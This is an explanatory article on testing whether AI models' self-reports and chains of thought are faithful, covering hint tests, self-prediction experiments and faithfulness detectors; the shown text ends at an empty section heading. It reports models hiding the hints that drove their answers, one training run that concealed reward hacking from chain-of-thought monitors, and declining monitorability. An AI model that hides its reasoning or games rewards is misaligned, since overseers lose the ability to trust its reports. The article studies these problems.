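# Checking what AI models say about their own reasoning, and whether the check holds in new contexts

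## What a model's self-report claims and what could make it true

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People routinely ask chat systems built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, how they reached an answer, what they are attending to, or whether their training left them with a bias. The replies are self-reports, which are statements by a model about its own reasoning, current internal state or learned behaviour. Researchers test self-reports by comparing them with the model's behaviour and with the numbers inside the model. These tests are most useful where other evidence is scarce. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) mentions outputs too long for a person to follow, behaviour too rare to observe reliably, and claims about purely internal reasoning.

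### An answer and its explanation

A simple addition problem lets us compare a model's report with its computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other handles only the last digits, where a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

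Schools teach that method of addition, but the trace showed a different one. When the researchers repeated the trace on the conversational prompt, they found the same features (internal units that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept). This suggests that the model did not use one method for a bare sum and another in conversation.

The trace needs scrutiny too, because it runs through a "replacement model", a more legible approximation of the original, and so yields hypotheses about Claude. The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The team tested the last-digit path directly. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active when the model predicts the year of a journal citation, in a case where volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 implies 1995. Swapping in the feature for 9 plus 9 moved the predicted year to 1998, as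 expected, so the digit path is well supported. It is less certain that the model does no carrying, because the trace recovers only a fraction of the computation. Part of the reply was right, since the model does use a memorised fact about 6 and 9.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a likely reason for the mismatch. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had no such text to copy when learning to compute them internally.

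### Three kinds of claim

Claude's reply was about how it reached its answer, 95. A report like that is true if the steps it names took place in the computation and contributed to the answer, whether or not the answer is correct. The same standard applies to a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, when someone reads it as an account of how the model reached the answer.

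Other reports describe the model's internal state at the moment of reporting. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He could detect the word's representation inside the model as it wrote. The representation was weaker, but still above baseline, when he told the models *not* to think about the word. So a reply like "I have aquariums in mind" can be right or wrong about the model's state at that moment.

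Reports on what training changed are harder to tie to a particular moment. Atkinson and colleagues train models to make choices for invented characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines by giving fixed weights to noise, price and other features. The training data contain his choices but not the weights. After training, the researchers ask the model to state the weights. Its answer is true if it matches the weights that best explain the model's own choices over many trials, since a single choice isn't enough to determine them. These learned weights may differ from the ones the trainers intended, so a model that learned the preferences imperfectly can still describe its own weights accurately.

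The evidence an evaluator needs depends on these differences. Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* separates behavioural self-descriptions, which concern outputs, from mechanistic ones, which concern a model's features, circuits or parameters. Anyone can check the washing-machine weights from the model's outputs, given enough trials, but checking the claim about carrying the 1 requires examining the model's computation.

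### What there is to look at

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, has 40 layers. Each layer uses these lists to compute an update, then adds it to them. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, while other components work on each position separately. The running total at a position is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is called an activation.

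Activations can be treated as points in a space with many dimensions, and a concept direction is a direction in that space that correlates with a concept. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, use a common recipe. They take the activation $h_c$ at the end of the prompt "Tell me about *c*", subtract the average $\bar h$ for English words in general, and scale the difference to length one:

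$$v_c = \frac{h_c - \bar h}{\lVert h_c - \bar h\rVert}$$

Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that $v_c$ will track the concept on other prompts.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels, for instance activations from true and false statements. If it classifies new cases well, the information is there to be read. The model may still make no use of it. To find out, researchers turn to steering: they add a direction to the activations during a run, or remove it, and see what changes. Zou and colleagues add it in proportion to the activation's own size, with a strength $\alpha$:

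$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, v_c$$

In concept injection, a researcher uses steering to insert a concept into the model and asks the model whether it notices anything.

A model's activations differ with every input, while its weights, which determine how each layer acts, change only in training. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Researchers often leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a large weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries. Researchers can later remove the adapter, even one layer at a time, which helps them find where the model stores what it learned in fine-tuning.

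### True for the wrong reason

A report is faithful if it matches what the model does or computes. It is grounded if the process it describes produces the report, so that changing the process would change the report. Atkinson and colleagues use "introspection" only for reports with both properties.

A model's description of itself can be correct without depending on the fact it describes. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". This is correct (a transformer is the standard design for these systems), but the model may say it only because training taught it the phrase. A system with a different architecture, trained on the same phrase, would describe itself the same way and be wrong.

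A confabulation is a plausible account that does not derive from the thing it claims to describe. Some are easy to detect because they describe something the model could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini's account included reading the poem aloud several times. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 is harder to detect, because it describes nothing impossible and could be identified as a confabulation only from the trace. A confabulated report can also be true by luck, so checking for accuracy alone will not catch it.

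Comșa and Shanahan propose a deliberately "lightweight" test that counts a report as introspective if it is accurate and some causal process connects the internal state to it. For example, a model could pass by judging how odd its own recent text is and inferring its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) offer a counterexample in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes. The man then correctly reports that he has a fever, and his body temperature caused the report, but he learned of the fever the same way a bystander would.

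Their remedy is to require privileged access, which a model has if it can report facts about itself more accurately than another model could with the same evidence and resources. They tested the temperature example on four GPT and Gemini models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Models also judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it. Temperature is a single setting of little practical interest, but the experiment shows the value of comparing a model's self-reports with other models' judgments.

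The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence on privileged access is mixed. In one experiment it covers, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of it. In another, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own internal probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

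Li builds these ideas into a three-part definition of introspection. Self-consistency means that the self-description fits the model's behaviour or mechanisms. Causality means that a change in one causes a change in the other. Privileged access means that the model describes itself better than a second model could with equal resources and the same view of the first model's inputs and outputs. Li gives the example of a medical model that leans towards whatever diagnosis the user suggests. If the model is self-consistent, it reports that influence. If it also meets the causality condition, its report changes when training removes the habit.

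Li also wants the report to influence the process, so that training the model to state that it ignores users' suggestions would make it ignore them. That would be useful for control, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a present report is true needs the process to influence the report. Lindsey further requires that this influence not pass through text the model has already written, and that the model in some way register that it is in the state, beyond putting the state into words. He grants that his experiments give only indirect evidence of this last property.

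### The human precedent

The suspicion that fluent explanations may have little to do with what they explain comes from psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the interviewers asked about it directly.

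A second study gives better evidence about privileged access. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with a passage about a messy crib and some without. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted nearly the same pattern of effects. Those who had read the passage were no better at judging its effect than those who guessed. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves using ready-made theories about what causes what. When such a report is correct, it is because the theory happens to fit the case, so the report is accurate without being grounded.

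Their evidence has limits, some of which they state. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and their criticism applies only to what people say about causes. They accepted that people know their current sensations and the focus of their attention well. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* raises this point against sceptics who forget it.

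Later work gives more support to introspection, even about causes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then asked how much each attribute had counted. The average correlation between the stated weights and the weights fitted to a person's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy were clearly less accurate. The evidence on people is therefore too mixed for a general verdict on introspection, but it supports testing each kind of report separately and including an outsider for comparison.

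### When the context changes

Suppose a self-report passes its test. The result holds for the cases in the test, and any difference between those cases and the ones where people rely on the report is a distribution shift. Five matter most for self-reports:

- The topic changes. Claude's last-digit feature kept its role when the task moved from sums to journal citations, which is encouraging. The temperature reports, on the other hand, flipped with one adjective in the request.
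- The conversation grows long. A concept direction found on short prompts may come to mean something else. The model also has more of its own text to read, and can infer from it what it could not report directly. Lindsey mentions a model that might work out that a user has bypassed its safety training from the oddity of its earlier replies.
- The model takes on a role. Most first-person text in training describes somebody else, as the essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues, so a model need not connect the word "I" with its own internal states. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, compares such output to a fictional character's diary, which can read as introspective although no such person exists. If a prompt asks for a nervous detective, "I am unsure" may be true of the detective only.
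- Training continues. Teaching a model to explain itself can alter its behaviour enough to make the original explanations false, as Li notes. The change can also be for the better: in one model that Atkinson and colleagues trained, reports on learned preferences went from poor to good while the choices themselves improved only modestly.
- The evaluator moves to another model. Atkinson and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same choices. All came to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. Instruments need rebuilding as well, and Zou and colleagues had to pick the layer and steering strength afresh for each model they studied.

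After any of these shifts, a check can fail because the report no longer matches the computation or because the instrument no longer measures the concept. Li points out that parts of a neural network can encode one concept in one context and something completely different in another.

Suppose an evaluator of Li's medical model has a probe for "the user's suggestion is driving this diagnosis". The probe and the model's reports agree on short questions, but in long consultations the model reports that it considered only the symptoms while the probe signals influence. The report may have become false. Or the probe may have been detecting all along only that a suggestion was *present*, which went along with influence in short questions but doesn't in long consultations. The disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Continued agreement would also be weak evidence that the reports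 are true, because the mere mention of a suggestion could be triggering both the probe and the report. The evaluator needs a third source of evidence, and the easiest test is to delete the suggestion and see whether the diagnosis changes.

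## Comparing the stated reasons with behaviour

Testing whether a user's suggestion influenced an answer takes one extra query with the suggestion deleted. In many other tests, the evaluator also changes the model's input and compares its resulting behaviour with its stated reasons. Passing some of these tests shows more than passing others. A model that reports following a hint has identified one influence on one answer, whereas a model that correctly reports its decision weights has described how much each of several influences counts over many answers. Neither result shows that the model has information about itself beyond what an outside observer could work out, and testing that requires a second model.

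### Planting a hint

Researchers more often add a hint than delete one. They ask a question without a hint, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very likely caused the switch, and the researchers read the chain of thought to see whether the model mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted biases in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These included an answer attributed to an expert and a pattern in the position of the right answers. Models followed the biases and wrote explanations that never mentioned them.

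Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a larger version in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU (school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outcomes, improved the rates modestly and then stopped helping. When it taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

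*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, describes a careful way to score the test. The hints point to wrong answers, and only questions that the model gets right unaided count, so it is hard to blame a switch on the model's own mistakes. The questions are open-ended, because a model choosing among a few options will sometimes land on the hinted one by chance. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judges whether the chain of thought explicitly acknowledges the hint's influence:

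$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the model acknowledges the hint's influence}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly, but a hint changes its answer to a wrong one on 200 of them, and the model admits the hint's influence in 50 of those cases. Its admission rate is 25%. The calculation leaves out the 800 questions on which the hint didn't change the answer, so a model that often follows hints can have the same rate as one that rarely does.

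A high rate does not by itself show that a model has access to what changed its answer, because a model that habitually credits every hint in its prompt would also score 100%. The 800 questions where the hint did not change the model's answer can test for this. If the model credits the hint on those questions too, its admissions are just a habit. A low rate is easier to interpret, since the model has left out something that changed its answer.

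Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of Chen's six hints, a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than size did.

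The kind of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged hints that played on consistency only 35.5% of the time, and sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with someone, 53.9% of the time. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An evaluator who had tested only harmful hints would have called the model candid, but that conclusion would have failed under a simple distribution shift, from harmful to helpful hints on similar puzzles.

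Part of the variation comes from the scoring. Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers fell as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Differences of a few points between models or papers therefore mean little.

The result also depends on which text the evaluator reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the thinking. Either way, a user who sees only the answer gets a much less complete account than an evaluator who can read the reasoning.

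Other researchers alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If corrupting a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't rely on that step as written. How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied substantially by task.

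### Visible reasoning in current models

Most of these tests used models that are now a year or more old. For newer models, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, mostly study monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can catch a system doing something undesirable. This is a looser requirement than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can leave out much of the model's reasoning and still reveal misconduct.

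The outlook was fairly good until the spring of 2026. OpenAI's *Monitoring monitorability*, published in December 2025, found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, reported that models had little ability to shape their visible reasoning on request, which makes it hard for them to hide things from a reader. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was already an exception, but nobody had noticed. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that the model has very strong control over its chain of thought, and that the benchmark for measuring this didn't exist when the model came out.

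Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its system card, quoted in The Stack, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models". Another passage, included in *Astra is hard to monitor*, states that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) tracks how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Lower perplexity before fine-tuning, which means the model predicts text better, improved unwritten reasoning, as did some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning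 as they grow more intelligent. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning.

AISI reached a similar conclusion in December from its own tests of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), explains that this matters because one AI agent commonly monitors another by reading its actions and reasoning.

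*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技, reports that Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. These models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave out content in ordinary use.

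*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate study with a broader set of tasks, puts Astra's limit at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra scored close to the test's maximum. The same group's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

None of these figures measures how often models are unfaithful, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write down honestly how it solved it. But they change what we can learn from a hint test. Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, and models could always do it without writing any down. Until recently, models couldn't finish a long calculation without writing it out, which gave readers a reason to trust the written steps on hard problems. Readers no longer have that reason for problems that Astra can solve silently.

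Training can also make a model less likely to mention what it does. Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the chain of thought. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card, as quoted by Cheng. (A reward hack earns the reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring.) Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the frequency of those words stayed roughly constant. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have wrongly indicated that hacking was falling. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used training for the opposite purpose, making degraded chains of thought more informative again.

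### Working out the weights from many choices

A hint test checks one influence at a time, but most decisions depend on several. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) devised an experiment and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Atkinson and colleagues later adapted it for their washing-machine buyer.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make and five attributes to consider. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew a random weight between -100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character always takes the option with the higher weighted total. The models trained on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all, without seeing the weights. They could not guess the preferences from common sense, because a character was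 as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

The models then made 50 new choices per character, each in its own conversation. From these the researchers estimated the weights by logistic regression, which finds the weights $w_i$ that best predict the choices. In its standard form, for options A and B with values $a_i$ and $b_i$ on attribute $i$,

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i w_i (a_i - b_i)}}$$

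In ten further conversations per character, the models considered a decision but reported only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The researchers averaged these reports and correlated them with the weights inferred from the models' choices. Because the choices and reports came from separate conversations, a model couldn't work out the weights by looking back at its choices.

Here is the comparison on invented numbers for one condo buyer:

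| | Floor area | Ceiling height | Light | Quiet | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights implied by choices | 0.8 | -0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | -0.7 |
| Weights the model reports | 0.6 | -0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | -0.6 |
| Weights implied in a new context | -0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | -0.7 |

Write $w$ for the implied weights and $v$ for the reported ones, with means $\bar w = 0$ and $\bar v = 0.06$. The correlation is

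$$r = \frac{\sum_i (w_i - \bar w)(v_i - \bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i - \bar w)^2 \, \sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}} = \frac{1.27}{\sqrt{1.48 \times 1.152}} \approx 0.97$$

The model's report is very accurate here. Suppose the buyer instead wants a condo to rent out rather than live in, and the first two weights fitted to the model's choices swap while its reported weights stay the same. The numerator falls to -0.03 and the denominator doesn't change, so the correlation falls to about -0.02. Three of the five reported weights are as accurate as before, but the report as a whole is no better than random. The evaluator would have to fit the weights again, using choices made in the new context, to find this out.

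Correlation also ignores scale. If the model halved every number in its report, $r$ would still be 0.97. This is mostly harmless for choices like these, because only the relative sizes of the weights determine which option the model picks.

In the real experiment, the choices followed the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models' reports correlated with the weights implied by their choices at 0.54 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62) and 0.50 (0.42 to 0.59), respectively. When the original models, which had not been trained on the characters, gave reports, these correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and -0.01. So almost all of the reports' accuracy came from something the models learned in training on the characters, rather than from general knowledge about buyers.

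A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for roughly 30% of the variation in the weights. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because errors in weights fitted to 50 choices lower the correlation. Even so, an evaluator would want a much higher correlation before relying on the report for a single decision. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 for both models.

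Plunkett and colleagues also tried 100 new characters for whom the models had no trained preferences and had to rely on their own ideas, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The reports correlated with the weights behind those choices at 0.46 and 0.40. Common sense could again explain this apparent success in a new context, because the same ideas about Valjean could produce both the choices and the report. When Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Qwen3 family, all but the smallest model reported better than chance before any training on preferences, and they suspect common sense is the reason. After training, their models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, but their reports correlated *negatively* with their own choices.

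Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to have shown introspection. Training a model to choose as Macbeth would may also teach it to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly, without any introspection. Behaviour alone can't show whether the model is introspecting or has only learned the description, though Atkinson and colleagues have since found an internal difference between models that report accurately and models that don't.

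### Self-prediction against prediction by another model

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models have privileged access to facts about themselves. The researchers fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. Each model predicted these properties of its own answers better than other models trained on the same facts about its behaviour did. The researchers concluded that models can know things about themselves that their training data doesn't contain.

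Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by working out its answer silently and then reading off the second character. That would give the model an advantage over outsiders, but a narrow one, because it would have access to what it would say but not to why it would say it.

Another objection is that model A may be better placed than model B to learn A's behaviour because the two models differ. A may have trained on different data or find different patterns easy to learn, and either difference could give it an advantage even if it never uses its own internal state. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) addresses this problem with an experiment on 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including pairs that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started.

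They chose grammar because there a model's internal knowledge is easy to measure. Take two sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ that differ by about a word, one grammatical and the other not. The model's direct preference is the difference between the log probabilities it gives them:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English, using eight wordings of the question, and computed its preference, $\Delta$Meta, from the probabilities of the two possible replies. If model A can introspect, its $\Delta$Meta should track its own $\Delta$Direct more closely than that of a very similar model B. Binder and colleagues had varied which model makes the prediction, whereas this test compares A's answers with the probabilities of different models.

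All the models did better than chance by both methods, so they understood the questions. But a model's answers often disagreed with its own probabilities (κ was around 0.25). On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, one model's answers matched another's probabilities better the more similar the two models were. Comparing a model's answers with its own probabilities gave no improvement beyond this trend. Only pairs of unrelated models differed significantly from a model paired with itself. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

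Similarity explains these results without any introspection, and it could explain much of Binder and colleagues' result too. But the twin comparison has a weakness. The more similar B is to A, the less A can know about itself that isn't also true of B, so the comparison could miss a small advantage. Binder and colleagues also trained their models to predict themselves, while Song, Mahowald and Hu used theirs without such training, and privileged access may appear only after training. Fine-tuning two near-twins, each to predict itself and the other, would combine the strengths of both designs. Until then, it is safer to assume that a model has no special insight into its own behaviour unless a comparison with a similar model shows otherwise.

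### Skills without explanations

A model that can report weights or predict its own answers may still be unable to describe a procedure it carries out. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* trained two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to do tasks without writing any reasoning, then asked them to explain how they did the tasks.

Table lookup is the cleanest of the tasks. The prompt contains one table that maps Greek letters to numbers and another that maps numbers to colours. The model gets two letters and must name a colour. The rule, which the instructions don't mention, is to subtract the smaller number from the larger and look up the colour for the result. If alpha is 9 and beta is 4, the answer is the colour listed under 5. Both tables change with every example, so the model can't memorise answers and almost certainly has to compute the difference. The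 evaluator therefore knows one step that a correct explanation must include.

The models learned to do the task but couldn't give the correct reason for their answers. They also learned a small board game in which a piece may capture only from certain "hot" squares, but invented false rules when asked to explain their moves. Their explanations of chess moves were no better. Both models could explain a control task, sorting numbers in increasing order, though not reliably.

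Even that success may have been a guess, since increasing order is the most obvious rule. When the researchers replaced subtraction with addition, the models often stated the right rule, but they had guessed it about as often *before* training. Plunkett and colleagues had used untrained models as a control for the same reason, because without one an evaluator can mistake a lucky guess for self-knowledge.

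Several differences may explain why GPT-4o can report five numerical weights while these models can't mention one subtraction. These models are smaller, and they learned the tasks so narrowly that small variations led to mistakes. Chess training also damaged their ability to explain anything about chess. The questions differ too. The prompt in Plunkett's experiment names the five attributes, so the model only has to attach a number to each, whereas a model asked about the lookup task has to come up with "subtract" by itself. Success on a prompt like Plunkett's is therefore poor evidence that a model can describe a process when nobody has supplied the terms.

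Letting the models reason in words didn't fix this. When the researchers trained both models on the board game with reinforcement learning and let them use a chain of thought freely, both learned to play but neither learned to state the rules. Throughout training, gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know the rules.

### When the detector meets new material

Nobody can check millions of chains of thought by hand, so researchers build detectors that score each one for faithfulness. Like the probe in the medical example, a detector can rely on features that only correlated with unfaithfulness in its training examples, such as length, language or format. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors for this problem in *SIFT*. Paraphrasing or translating a chain of thought should not change a detector's verdict if the answer still depends on the stated reasoning as much as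 before.

The team built 14,996 chains of thought from 750 questions on mathematics, common sense and other reasoning. No one can observe faithfulness directly, so the labels come from audits and from how the team built the examples. For instance, the team planted a decisive cue that the reasoning leaves out. The table shows how well each detector separates faithful from unfaithful reasoning, measured by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random faithful example above a random unfaithful one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The last two columns show how often a verdict flips after a change that should not affect it, and how much of this flipping the team attributes to random differences between training runs of the same detector.

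| What the detector uses | Familiar material | New subject | New model | New language | Verdicts that flip | Part due to random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the cue | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.310 | 0.093 |
| Responses to edited reasoning | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.280 | 0.084 |
| Probe on the final layer | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.250 | 0.075 |
| Mix of behaviour and internals | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.270 | 0.081 |
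| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.282 | 0.232 |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.102 | 0.028 |

The two purely behavioural detectors (first two rows) do best on familiar material, but their performance drops the most when the subject changes. An evaluator who picked the detector with the best result in the first column would get the one that does worst on a new subject.

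SIFT, the team's own detector, tracks how activations change across layers and steps, and its training penalises rules that work only on one kind of material. Its performance drops least on new material but starts from the lowest level, and it meets its error guarantee only by giving no verdict on 51% of cases. When SIFT and a simple ensemble of detectors each gave verdicts on 70% of cases, the difference between them was not statistically significant. A version of SIFT trained on one model averaged 0.76 on that model and 0.58 on others. Training on four models raised the average on new models to 0.65.

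Mohammad and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the instability comes from random variation and that distribution shift is the lesser problem. Their figures support this only for the detector that uses attention, where random variation accounts for 0.232 of 0.282 (82%). It accounts for about 30% in the other four existing detectors and 27% in SIFT, so most of the flips in those five come from distribution shift. Training a detector several times and averaging the results takes little compute and is worth doing, but it will not make the detector safe to use on a new subject. The models in the study are mostly small and the only language pair is English and Turkish, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger systems or other languages.

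The paper also proves three theorems. One explains how an accurate detector can be unstable. Let $m$ be the distance between a detector's score and its threshold. Suppose that a harmless change alters some irrelevant feature, such as length, by $\Delta$, and that this moves the score by $\gamma\Delta$. The verdict can flip only if $m$ is smaller than the movement, and half of such movements go towards the threshold:

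$$P(\text{flip}) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, P\big(|m| \le \gamma |\Delta|\big)$$

If the distances from the threshold follow a bell curve and the movement is half its standard deviation, at least 19% of verdicts flip. AUROC doesn't reveal this, because it depends on the ranking of all the examples, while flips depend on how many lie near the threshold. The proof assumes that changes are small, equally likely to go either way, and unrelated to how close the case was to the threshold. Translation into Turkish is not a small change. With length as the irrelevant feature, the formula predicted a minimum flip rate of 0.019 for the attention detector, but the observed rate was 0.282, so length is not the main cause.

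Another theorem shows that a detector that may decline to judge can keep its error rate below a chosen limit with high confidence, given enough audited examples. But those examples must come from the same distribution as the cases it will judge, and this condition is no longer met in a new context. The guarantee is also modest, because under the limit the team chose in advance, up to a quarter of the verdicts SIFT gives may be wrong.

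The remaining theorem applies to every test that relies on behaviour alone. If a faithful model and an unfaithful one respond identically to every intervention an evaluator can make, no detector that sees only those responses can tell them apart, because it receives the same input from both. More data from the same interventions would not help, though a new kind of intervention might. For example, a model that really did carry the 1 when adding could give the same answers and the same explanation as Claude, however many sums an evaluator set.

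## Finding the internal concept a report refers to

An evaluator has to look inside two models to tell them apart if they behave identically. Suppose a model judges a news story and then reports, "I checked whether the claim was true." No activation is labeled this way, so the evaluator has to turn the sentence into a prediction about activations, which is easier for some words than for others.

"True" is fairly easy to find, because the evaluator can collect claims known to be true or false and look for a difference in the activations they produce. "Checked" requires more evidence because it refers to something the model did. The information about truth has to be present before the answer begins, and the answer has to depend on it. A testable version of the report might be that, between the last word of the claim and the first word of the answer, the middle layers carry information about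 whether the claim is true, and that changing this information changes the answer. A model could carry the information without its answer depending on it.

The evaluator also has to decide which layers and tokens to examine. A model with 40 layers produces 12,000 activations on a 300-token prompt, and searching them all for the best match will turn up some good matches by chance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) avoids this by using a range of layers that other researchers had already published, so its own labels did not influence the choice.

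### Probes, averages and learned features

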